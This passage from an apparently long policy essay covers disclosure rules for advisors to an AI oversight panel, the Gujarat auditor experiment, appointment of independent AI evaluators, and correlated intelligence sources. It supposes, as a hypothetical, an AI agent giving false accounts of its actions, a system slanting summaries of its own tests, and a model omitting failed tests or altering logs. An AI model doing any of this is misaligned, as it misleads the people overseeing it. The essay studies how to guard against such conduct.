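| Canada, 2026 | Foreign principals, including states and economic entities | Arrangements that the commissioner has reviewed | 2 public entries and about 30 filings at the first deadline |

### Who registers

The UK figure comes from a minister's written answer, which Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Influence Registration Scheme* (2026) reproduces. The true number of registrations may be higher, because the government doesn't publish enhanced-tier entries unless they concern political influence, and it can withhold others for safety. In January 2026 the minister declined to say how many breaches the government had found, according to Parallel Parliament. He said an annual report would give the number of registrations, charges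 and convictions, with the first to follow as soon as practicable after 30 June 2026. We can't tell from the figure of 11 whether the UK has few foreign agents or whether agents have failed to register.

Canada's figures have a similar weakness. The commissioner, Anton Boegman, had received about 30 submissions by the 3 October deadline for existing arrangements. Global News' *Canada's new foreign agents database has received just 30 registrations* reports that an opposition MP put compliance at 1%, based on the government's estimate that 2,422 people and businesses would register. Bronskill (2026), *Foreign influence commissioner expects registration to increase as awareness grows*, gives another official estimate of about 1,767 registrants a year, which would put compliance at 1.7%. Both estimates are forecasts, and the larger one relied partly on Australia's registers. Boegman told MPs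 that his office doesn't know how many people have to register. The law was also only two months old.

The first two public entries in Canada's foreign influence registry came from South Korea's honorary consul in Alberta and a woman who had worked on educational and leadership events for the US State Department. They are unlikely to be the people Parliament was worried about. Boegman has said his office leaves covert interference to the intelligence and security agencies, according to CityNews' *Foreign influence registry will build Canada's democratic 'resilience'* (2026).

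Australia's scheme has been running longer, but a parliamentary committee that reviewed it in 2024 noted with concern the low number of registrations and "minimal compliance and enforcement".

The American record shows how much exemptions can matter. The number of organisations registered under FARA peaked in the late 1980s and fell sharply in the mid-1990s, according to Mondaq's *A History Of FARA Registration*. The fall coincided with a 1995 law that let many lobbyists register elsewhere. The timing doesn't prove that the law caused the fall, but a 2016 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general also cited the law as a reason for weak enforcement. Prosecutors became more active after the audit, but in February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi limited criminal charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

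Danilewitz and colleagues found no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025. The Justice Department cited Bondi's memo when it dropped foreign-agent charges against Congressman Henry Cuellar. Yet organisations registered at about the same rate as the year before, or higher. Prosecutors have five years to bring charges, so a firm that ignores the law under one administration may be prosecuted under the next. Law firms and lobbyists also have reputations to protect. Neither reason would do much to persuade an agent whose work depends on secrecy to register.

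In August 2026 the department said it was considering a final rule to revise the FARA regulations, but gave no date for it. According to Covington, a law firm, the rule would widen exemptions that companies and law firms rely on and clarify how to label digital media. If the 1990s are a guide, wider exemptions will lead to fewer filings.

The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Security Controls* (2026) covers the security of the FARA computer system, so it doesn't help in judging whether the law works. The auditors found one weakness, and the office published only a summary to avoid helping attackers. An oversight body that collects its advisors' financial details should expect to need the same kind of audit.

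### Designing the duty for advisors on AI

Foreign-agent laws depend on an arrangement between two parties. An advisor who pastes a 200-page evaluation into a chatbot and copies out the summary has no arrangement with the company that built the chatbot, and may not know that the summary leaves anything out. So advisors on AI should have to disclose the tools they use as well as the people they work for.

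Existing rules already require some of this disclosure. The US House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to the hearing. Under Rule 37.6 of the US Supreme Court, outsiders who file a brief must generally state whether a party's lawyer wrote any of it and who helped to pay for it. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted their filings or that a person had checked what it wrote. A body that reviews AI systems can require all of these disclosures and also ask whether the company that built the writing tool has a stake in the decision.

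Each person who signs a submission or speaks at a hearing should file a disclosure form, as each active member of a lobbying firm does under FARA. The body's own consultants should file one too. The developer should separately list everyone it has paid to work on or speak about the system, so that staff can check the forms against the list. American drug companies already report their payments to doctors, which lets researchers check what doctors declare in journal articles.

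A workable rule is to require disclosure when an AI system chose, worded, translated or condensed any of the content. If correcting a comma also counted as using AI, every advisor would answer yes and members would stop reading the answers. For money, the body could require disclosure of $1,000 or more received over three years from the developer, its investors or its competitors. Some advisors will be unsure what they must disclose. The Department of Justice gives formal opinions on real cases for $96 and aims to answer within 30 days. An oversight body should name a clerk who can answer advisors' questions for free before the hearing.

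*Exemptions.* The body should not exempt AI-written text from disclosure merely because a person reviewed it. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of some AI-written text on matters of public interest, but exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. Under a similar rule, an advisor could skim an AI-written summary, sign it and claim the exemption. Someone who has already declared a payment elsewhere can attach a copy of that declaration, but should still file the form. A whistleblower can make the declaration confidentially to the vetter, who describes the source to members without giving a name.

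Disclosure rules may also frighten off charities and academics. A Canadian MP raised the concern that governments can use foreign influence laws to suppress civil society. Boegman replied that his law applies only when someone has an arrangement with a foreign principal and is trying to influence a political process. An oversight body can reduce the risk by keeping its disclosure form to one page and requiring it only from people whose evidence members will use. The public should not have to file one to comment in a consultation.

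Suppose 60 people file disclosure forms in a year, staff check 12 at random, and a check exposes a false form half the time. Each false form then has a 10% chance of being exposed, and someone who files one a year for five years has about a 41% chance of being caught at least once. Random checks alone are weak against an advisor who appears only once, so staff should also check the form of anyone whose claim could decide the vote.

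For each check, staff ask for earlier drafts, the AI conversation history and any invoices. They can also ask the advisor to explain a difficult passage without notes. They should not rely on software meant to detect AI-written text, because it can wrongly flag text that people wrote entirely themselves.

Here is a short form, completed by a hypothetical professor who will testify to the panel of seven about the AI agent.

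| Question | The professor's answer | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked you to appear, and whose view will you give? | The developer suggested me. The view is my own. | Enter the suggestion in the provenance register. |
| Who has paid you or your employer for related work in the past three years, or offered to? | The developer gave my laboratory $80,000. | List him as a witness with a tie to the developer. |
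| Which AI systems chose, worded, translated or condensed any of your text? Which parts? | The developer's assistant summarised the evaluation in section 2. | Remove section 2 from the members' papers. |
| Who built them? Does any share a model with the system under review? | The developer. It uses the same model as the agent. | Have someone rewrite the summary from the worksheets without that model. |
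| Which sources did you read yourself? | The summary and the evaluator's conclusions. | Send him the worksheets before he testifies. |
| Who else saw or changed the text? | The developer's lawyers removed one paragraph. | Ask for the paragraph and the reason. |
| Will you keep your drafts and AI records for three years, and correct this form within seven days if anything changes? | Yes. | Include the form in the spot checks. |

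Without the fifth question, members might assume that a professor who testifies about an evaluation has read it. Once he has the worksheets, he may notice the three false accounts.

### What readers do with a disclosure

The usual argument for disclosure is that readers who know about an interest can allow for it. Experiments give little support for this.

For *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly change this effect, although 92% of the participants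 who saw one believed it.

The readers were not necessarily mistaken, since an AI-written argument that is as accurate as a human one shouldn't be discounted just because a machine wrote it. The labels also gave no hint that the author had a stake in the policy. A panel member who reads "the system under review wrote this summary of its own test results" has a much better reason for doubt, and might respond differently. Still, the experiment is a strong reason not to rely on a footer that says "AI-assisted".

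Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the disclosure of a financial interest. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. An advisor who had examined the jar closely gave each estimator a suggestion. Estimators earned more when their guesses were accurate, and so did some advisors. Other advisors earned more when the estimator guessed high, and the researchers told some of the estimators about this conflict of interest.

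Disclosure made the advice worse. Advisors with a conflict suggested about $20 on average when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators discounted the advice more heavily after a disclosure, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. Their guesses rose from about $17 to about $18, and they earned less money. Cain and colleagues suggest that an advisor who expects a discount may exaggerate to make up for it, and that an advisor who has given fair warning may feel freer to mislead.

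Unlike the estimators, an oversight panel can demand worksheets, question an advisor for an hour, and refuse to hear him again. Advisors may also behave better when their reputations are at stake. So we can't predict the size of the effect on a regulator from a coin-guessing game. But panel members will probably still find it hard to decide how much to discount an advisor's claims, because they can know that a professor's laboratory received $80,000 without knowing how far his judgment has shifted or which of his statements are affected.

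Later experiments suggest how to use disclosure better. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found in *The Burden of Disclosure* that people can trust an advisor less after a disclosure and still feel more pressure to follow the advice, partly because rejecting it would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when someone other than the advisor made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. A clerk should therefore give members the disclosure form before the hearing, the advisor should leave before members discuss his evidence, and members should wait until a later day to vote.

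Having to disclose conflicts of interest can also lead advisors to avoid them. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisors choose whether to accept a conflict. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, and they gave better advice as a result. This may be the best argument for requiring disclosure forms well before a hearing, while an academic can still refuse the developer's consulting fee. The requirement has this effect only on people who can avoid a conflict, which the developer's employees cannot.

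### Acting on the answers

Members are poor at adjusting for a declared interest, so the body should decide in advance how staff will respond to each disclosure. It can have them exclude a document, route it to a different part of the proceedings, or audit it.

*Exclusion* should be narrow and usually apply to texts rather than people. Members should not receive a summary that the reviewed system wrote of its own evaluation if someone can write another from the worksheets. A professor who submits such a summary may still know a great deal. If the body turned away everyone with a tie to the developer, it would lose most of the people who have worked on the system, including any who want to report a problem.

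*Routing* means putting evidence where members will understand what it is. The developer's paid experts can appear in the session where the developer argues its case, and staff should not count them as independent support for it. If three professors endorse the agent and all three relied on the developer's summary, the register should show one source. (A company that pays an evaluator to test its system raises further problems, because the evaluator produces the evidence as well as commenting on it.)

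An *audit* is appropriate when a declaration gives some reason to doubt evidence that is still usable. For example, if an unrelated company's AI model summarized a long report, staff can compare ten of the summary's claims with the original. If they find an important omission, they check the rest.

Disclosing who paid for a report also helps the panel recognise one commissioned by a rival. An "unsafe" verdict deserves much less weight if a rival may have controlled it, and members can't tell who was behind it from the verdict alone. If the form shows that a rival paid for the work, they can treat its author as the rival's witness and have someone else repeat the test.

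When advisors disclose whom they speak for, the oversight body knows whose report it is reading, so the channel is no longer controlled, though the report may still be slanted. This works only if the advisors themselves know whom they speak for. A professor can truthfully name the AI assistant he used without knowing that an outsider had tampered with it.

### Those who hide

An advisor secretly working for the developer can file a clean form, one that declares no ties. Suppose the panel puts the chance that an advisor is controlled at 20%, honest advisors always file clean forms, and nine in ten controlled advisors do too. A clean form then lowers the chance of control only to about 18%, and raises the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report from 3.4 to 3.6. If spot checks and penalties led half of the controlled advisors to declare their ties or withdraw, the figures after a clean form would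 be 11% and 4.8. These rates are invented, but they show why members shouldn't treat a blank "payments" line as proof of independence.

A register can make it riskier to hide a tie, partly because it gives the body a simple offence to prove. Showing that a developer secretly shaped an advisor's opinion is difficult, but an invoice can show that he left a payment off his form. The body may have no power to prosecute him, but it can strike his evidence from the record, refuse to hear him again and tell his employer. These penalties should be heavier than the consequences of an honest declaration. If declaring a tie always excludes an advisor from the hearing, while a false form has a 10% chance of exposure, he has a reason to lie.

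The body also needs a way to act when an advisor doesn't admit a tie. The Department of Justice sends a letter of inquiry when it has credible indications that someone should have registered. An oversight body can do the same when the developer's list of payments includes an advisor whose disclosure form doesn't mention any. If the advisor can't explain the discrepancy, the body can publish a finding that he has a tie to the developer, much as Australia does with its transparency notices. The body should let him reply before it publishes, since the developer may have made the mistake.

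The duty to disclose should continue after the hearing. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that the duty to register under FARA ends when the agent stops working for the principal, according to Danilewitz and colleagues. Under a similar rule, an advisor could testify, end the contract the next day and no longer have to disclose it. To prevent this, the sample form requires corrections and records for three years.

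None of these penalties would deter an AI system that slants its own summary. It has no fee or professional reputation to lose, and the person who signs the form may be as badly informed as the panel. The list of tools is the useful part of the form in this case. If someone later discovers that a model had been leaving out failed tests, staff can search the register for every submission it helped to write and tell members which of their decisions relied on those submissions.

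## Choosing, paying and checking outside evaluators

An evaluator paid by the developer has an incentive to please it to win the next contract, and disclosing the payment doesn't remove that incentive. An oversight body can weaken it by choosing the evaluator itself, paying with money the developer doesn't control, and having someone else repeat part of the work. The best evidence for this approach comes from factories in western India.

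### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and smoke. On paper, an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

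By 2009 the regulator, the auditors and the plants agreed that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

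- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. These repeat measurements are called back-checks.
- In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

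Towards the end, the colleges also took back-check measurements at a sample of plants under the old system, which showed how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates (dust and soot from the boiler), but the back-checks found 59% over it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with only 19% of the back-checks. Auditors who made up a reading seem to have picked one that would pass without attracting attention.

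If we treat the back-checks as correct, at least 88% of the plants over the particulate limit received a passing report. A plant within the limit was therefore at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as one over it, so a regulator learned almost nothing from a passing report about whether the plant met the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the rules made the difference. Some false reporting continued, though. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% of readings in back-checks.

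Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or 28% according to a later summary by Duflo and colleagues. The reduction came mainly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The way the regulator enforced those limits probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold. Plants cleaned up when an honest report was likely to lead to a penalty. Developers are likewise unlikely to change much if an oversight body appoints honest evaluators but approves every system anyway.

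The researchers estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300, but called these figures far from definitive.

### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test them separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubted that some would work alone. If the fee were fixed but there were no back-checks, a plant could secretly pay its auditor. If auditors were back-checked but not assigned, they would still gain business from a reputation for leniency. If they were assigned but paid a low fee, they could not afford to take the measurements.

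Reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, just as the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made auditors more accurate. Weaker evidence suggests that a recent back-check made a firm more careful at its other plants. Neither comparison was randomised.

Gujarat officially adopted the reforms in January 2015. No published study seems to have examined how they have worked since. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warned that the effect could shrink if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

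About 30% of the plants submitted no audit in a given year under either the old or the new system, and there were signs that especially dirty plants were staying out of the old one. Better rules for appointing evaluators can't help when a company avoids evaluation altogether.

### The arithmetic of back-checks

If a back-checker has a 20% chance of picking each reading, the chance of missing a given falsified reading is 0.8, and the chance of missing all of *n* falsified readings is 0.8 to the power *n*. An evaluator deciding whether to cheat will also consider the penalty, and benefits from cheating if the average penalty is smaller than the average gain.

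| Falsified readings | Chance that the back-checker examines at least one | Penalty needed to deter, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5.0 |
| 3 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 67% | 1.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.1 |

Back-checks are therefore good at catching routine fraud, like Gujarat's, but can easily miss a single falsehood that decides the outcome. If one false entry is enough to produce a favourable report that would earn an evaluator $500,000 in future contracts, the penalty has to exceed $2.5 million to deter it. Few oversight bodies can fine anyone that much, but losing its licence to evaluate might cost a firm as much.

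The panel of seven must guard against 3 false accounts in 400 tasks. A back-checker who repeats the evaluator's work on 80 random tasks will miss all three about half the time. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, the back-checker would need to recheck about 214 tasks. It takes less work, about 90 tasks, to recheck every result that could change the vote, which here means all 12 out-of-scope actions, and then 20% of the remaining 388 in case the evaluator recorded a harmful action as harmless.

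The figures in the table assume that the back-checker samples individual readings and recognises every falsified reading he examines. If he samples whole visits instead, and an auditor has falsified five readings on the same visit, the chance of examining any of them is only 20%. If he samples individual readings but recognises a falsification only 80% of the time, the chance of catching at least one of five falsified readings falls from 67% to 58%.

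The remaining assumption is that nobody controls the back-checker. If there is a 20% chance that the developer controls him too, the 67% falls to 54%, and no amount of extra checking can raise it above 80%. Gujarat's back-checkers came from colleges that audited a different class of plant, so they never competed for the same clients. A university laboratory that does no paid work for developers would be a reasonable equivalent for AI. But if the evaluator and the laboratory both use the developer's model to read the transcripts, the model could mislead both.

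A back-checker will sometimes disagree with an honest evaluator, because an AI agent may act differently when someone repeats a task. Pollution also varies from day to day, so the Gujarat researchers scored auditors on their average difference from the back-checks. The panel's back-checker should mostly re-score the original logs, using a copy that came from neither the evaluator nor the developer, and rerun a smaller number of tasks. One mismatch means little, but if the evaluator's result is more favorable to the agent in nine mismatches out of ten, the panel should ask why.

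If such a reform cut the chance of control as sharply as it cut false readings in Gujarat, a 20% chance would fall to 4%, and the likelihood ratio of a "safe" report would rise from 3.4 to 7.0. Nobody has tested whether evaluators of AI would respond as strongly as factory auditors did.

### Who hires AI evaluators

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a market much like the old one in Gujarat. AI companies largely decide whether an outsider tests their systems, who it is, what the tests cover and what the public learns. Some companies commission and pay for the work, and others simply grant access. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.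 (They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they have an interest of their own in how governments fund it.)

Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, the California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan recalls evaluators telling her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. The worry is about access as well as money, since a company that pays nothing can still shut out an evaluator who embarrasses it.

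Research cited by Kalkar and colleagues shows that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the companies' own staff, and that the two groups often share social circles and ideas about which risks matter. Because of these ties, an evaluator may miss a problem even when no one has asked for a favour.

In 2026 several American governments began to regulate evaluators or at least ask for them. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) explains the two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. Kalkar and colleagues summarise the Illinois law.

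| Measure | Must a company have an audit? | What it asks of the auditor | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 | No | Registration, no interest likely to impair objectivity, no review of its own earlier work | From 2029 |
| California SB 813 | No | Expertise, independence and documented methods, if it wants the state's designation | Application criteria due by May 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year, on catastrophic risks from large developers' systems | Competence and financial independence | From 2028 |
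| White House accord | Only by voluntary pledge | Independence from the company | Signed September 2026 |

Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) reports that an executive order brought forward some of California's deadlines, including the one for the application criteria.

The California laws let a company choose its own auditor or do without one. An audit can also reduce a company's legal liability, which gives it a reason to buy one and a further reason to want a favourable result. Illinois requires an audit, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law to decide who qualifies as an auditor. It is hard to see how an auditor can be "financially independent" of a company that pays its fee and may hire it again next year. Kalkar and colleagues place the White House accord in the same tradition of self-regulation.

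California's rules closely resemble the safeguards Gujarat already had in 2009, which included certification, limits on who could audit whom, and the threat of removal. Those safeguards failed when plants chose and paid their own auditors. AI evaluators may do better because there are few of them and each has a public reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation matters more in concentrated markets, but note that it did not keep American reporting reliable without regulation.

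Newsom also convened four experts, who published their recommendations on 18 November. They propose compulsory independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters reports that the state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of those who lose their independence. The group also suggests that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of companies hiring them. This is the most tentative of the proposals and the closest to the Gujarat reform. The group seems to expect companies to keep paying auditors, since it would fund a public computing project with a surcharge on the fees they pay.

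These were still proposals when Wiblin described them in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, shortly before the legislature's return on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, had pledged to follow through.

People who favour evaluation disagree about making it compulsory. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when they are only meeting a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan thinks strong requirements can stop companies from testing for show. Gujarat's audits were compulsory for 13 years and were still largely for show, which supports O'Shaughnessy. But a voluntary system lets the companies with the most to hide stay out, so it is probably better to make evaluation compulsory and have someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

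### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to "embed" independent evaluators in their companies, with access like an employee's. Newsom asked his experts in an executive order whether California should require this, according to *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (Random Lengths News, 2026).

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that evaluators need this level of access because testing only the finished model comes too late. By then the company may already be using the model internally and has a launch date to meet. An evaluator who arrives in the last week also sees only what the company has prepared. In the panel's case, an embedded evaluator could have copied the agent's logs during the tests instead of waiting for the developer to send them, but she would still have needed a record that the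 agent could not alter.

*In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (Brookings, 2026) states the main objection in its title. An evaluator with a staff badge and a thousand internal documents may still be unable to show that an agent reports its actions honestly. To show that, she needs a specific question, a test that could give an unwelcome answer, and a record that others can check. This objection is compatible with Apollo's argument, since access can be necessary without being sufficient.

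A harder disagreement is over who sets the terms. Anthropic has said that it will provide "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues find vague. Companies and evaluators already disagree about what evaluators may publish. Kalkar and colleagues fear that evaluators who work inside companies, on the companies' terms, will end up answering questions the companies choose.

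One proposal is for the evaluator to write a plan before testing begins, stating the question, the version of the system and the evidence needed to reach a conclusion. An outside arbitrator would settle disputes over access. If the evaluator never received the evidence, it could report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. The panel should treat this finding as a failure to show that the system is safe. Otherwise, a developer with a bad test result would benefit from withholding it.

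Embedding also creates a risk of dependence. An evaluator who has spent a year among the engineers may find it hard to write that their system is dangerous. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat auditors did become more honest when their incentives changed, but they spent about three days a year at each plant, so their example is weak evidence about evaluators who work at a company full-time.

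Splitting the job could keep the benefits of access with less of this risk. An embedded evaluator would collect the logs, watch the tests and note every request that the company refused. A team that had never worked at the company would then score the material and write the report. The embedded evaluator would answer to the panel and leave after a fixed term. Nobody seems to have tried this with AI, and it would require paying two teams and trusting both with the company's secrets.

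### Terms of appointment

*Pooled fees.* Kalkar and colleagues propose that companies pay into a compulsory fund, and that an administrator independent of them select and pay the evaluators. American listed companies already pay a compulsory fee to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Pooling means that an evaluator's next payment doesn't depend on giving the company a favorable report. Pooling doesn't stop a company from refusing access or offering an evaluator other work, so the rules also have to forbid evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test.

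A pool that developers pay into voluntarily is weaker than one required by law. Meta set up its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms, with $130 million in an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta for further money. A panel without legal backing can at least require the developer to deposit the full fee before the panel opens the developer's application, with no refund if the report is unfavorable.

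The fee must also pay for enough work, which Gujarat's old fees did not. Evaluators of AI often lack time, as SecureBio found when it tested Astra, so the terms should state a minimum number of working days. Any bonus the panel adds should reward agreement with the back-checks, as in Gujarat, because a bonus for each failure found would encourage false alarms.

*Random assignment.* Suppose five evaluators are qualified to test the agent, and one would secretly write whatever the developer wanted. If the developer knows which one and can choose its own evaluator, it will almost certainly hire that one. A random draw reduces the chance to one in five. But if the developer may reject three of the five without giving reasons, it can reject three of the others and raise the chance to one in two. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies object only to a documented conflict of interest or a gap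 in qualifications.

Few evaluators can test for, say, biological weapons risks, so a lottery could pick someone who can't do the job. The panel should first list the evaluators competent to test this system, publish the list, and then hold the draw in front of witnesses. If the list has only one name, the panel should spend more on back-checks.

Rotating auditors keeps them from depending on one developer, as Laux intends, and gives each newcomer a chance to notice what the last one overlooked. Gujarat's old system had a three-year limit, but it did little good because the plant also chose the next auditor. Rotation is much more useful when someone else chooses. It also loses expertise, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. For frontier AI systems, two years with no immediate renewal might be a sensible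 compromise, though no study has compared different terms.

*Publication rights.* Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in 2026 urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control. Publication lets other experts find mistakes and makes a report harder to suppress. Some details would help criminals or competitors, so Kalkar and colleagues suggest several versions of a report. The company and the supervising body would get the full version, and the public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it found and what it could not assess.

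The evaluator should send the full report and the worksheets directly to the panel at the same time as to the developer, so that staff don't depend on someone thinking to ask for the worksheets. The developer may reply and may ask for redactions in the public version, giving a reason for each, but it should not edit the panel's copy.

*Limits on later employment.* An evaluator who hopes to work for the developer has a reason to please it, whoever pays her now. AB 1405 restricts movement in the opposite direction by barring an auditor from assigning anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility for its subject at the audited company. A panel could add a rule that nobody who led an evaluation may take a job or consulting work with that developer for a year afterwards.

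This arrangement has the least evidence of the five. It may also discourage good people from becoming evaluators, because AI companies are the main other employers for people with the right skills. The panel could limit the rule to the two or three people who sign the report and pay them for part of the waiting period. Shares are easier to deal with. Anyone who owns stock in the developer, or whose close family does, should not work on the evaluation.

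## Using several sources that no single party can steer

An oversight body that has carefully chosen one evaluator may still want a second opinion. A second source helps only if it could have contradicted the first. If one party can steer several apparently separate channels (common control), their agreement adds little to a single report. German intelligence relied on such channels in Britain for most of the Second World War.

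### Agents who vouched for one another

Some of the spies Germany sent to Britain turned themselves in, and the British security service, MI5, caught others after they made mistakes. Those who agreed to cooperate kept reporting to Germany, but British officers decided what they reported. John Masterman, an Oxford historian, chaired the Twenty Committee, which oversaw this work and was named for the Roman numeral XX, a double cross. MI5 first used the agents to catch more spies and only later realised that it could use them to deceive Germany.

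Wulf Schmidt, a Danish citizen, parachuted into Cambridgeshire in September 1940. A captured agent had told the British when to expect him. He became the double agent "Tate", and Germany gave him the Iron Cross. Nathalie Sergueiew, a French journalist born in Saint Petersburg, became another double agent, "Treasure". Juan Pujol, a Spaniard known as "Garbo", was also a double agent. He invented more than twenty sub-agents, and Germany sent money to pay them.

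To the Germans, the agents looked like a varied set of sources. They had different nationalities and had reached Britain in different ways, and some seemed never to have met. A German officer who doubted Tate's reports could compare them with Treasure's, and the comparison would have reassured him, because the same British organisation controlled both agents.

In 1944 the agents helped persuade Germany that the main Allied landing would come near Calais instead of in Normandy. German commanders already expected Calais, so it is hard to say how much the agents added. Germany's other sources were not a real check either, because the Allies also sent out false radio traffic for German listeners and built dummy landing craft for German aircraft to photograph. Changing the method of observation does little good if the same opponent controls what there is to observe. A panel is in a similar position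 if all its evaluators test an AI agent on the developer's servers.

### One informant, many reports

Sources can also agree because they all go back to one person. An Iraqi who arrived at a German refugee centre in 1999 told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials knew him as "Curveball". A key part of the American case for war rested on his word alone, according to the National Security Archive.

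In October 2002 an American intelligence estimate concluded that Iraq had biological weapons. A later commission found that the estimate was "based almost exclusively" on an informant known as Curveball, as the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’* reports. Four months after the estimate, Colin Powell, the secretary of state, relied mainly on Curveball when he showed the United Nations drawings of the alleged weapons laboratories and described an accident that he said had killed 12 Iraqis. President Bush mentioned the laboratories in at least four speeches and statements before the war, and other world leaders repeated the claim, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAT Curveball Saga*. Someone who read the estimate, heard the speeches and watched Powell might have counted half a dozen authorities for claims that came mainly from one informant. The CIA was not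 able to interview Curveball until a year after the invasion.

Officials also described the story with more certainty as they passed it on. The German officer who supervised the case said his service had always told the Americans that the account was "not proven", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. Powell said the director of central intelligence had assured him the intelligence was "solid".

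In one apparent confirmation, American contractors made a "replication" of the Iraqi design and found that "it works", according to FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?*, which adds that the exact nature of the exercise is unclear. At best, the exercise showed that such a laboratory could exist. Someone with some technical knowledge can make up a story about a machine that would work, so the test did little to separate a true story from a false one. Similarly, an evaluator who reports that an agent's account of its actions is "plausible and internally consistent" has shown, at best, that the account could be true.

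Curveball made the story up himself, and nobody seems to have been controlling him. But the effect on a reader's evidence was the same as in the British case. A provenance register would have shown that all those documents traced back to one original account.

### Why more channels stop helping

Suppose that one party controls all the panel's channels with probability *c*, and that if it does, every channel says "safe". If nobody is in control, let *a* be the probability that all the channels say "safe" about a safe system, and *b* the probability that they all say it about an unsafe one. When every channel says "safe", the likelihood ratio is

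[(1 − *c*)*a* + *c*] / [(1 − *c*)*b* + *c*]

The numerator is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The denominator can't fall below *c*, because a controller would send the same reports about an unsafe system. Adding channels therefore can't raise the ratio above 1/*c*, the same limit as for a single channel, however good each channel is. If the chance of control is 20%, that limit is 5.

The table continues the earlier illustration. An honest channel reports "safe" for 95% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones, and each channel has a 20% chance of being controlled. In the middle column, there is a 10% chance that one party controls every channel, and the rest of each channel's risk is independent of the other channels.

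| Channels, all saying "safe" | One possible controller | Half of the risk shared | Entirely separate risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 40 |

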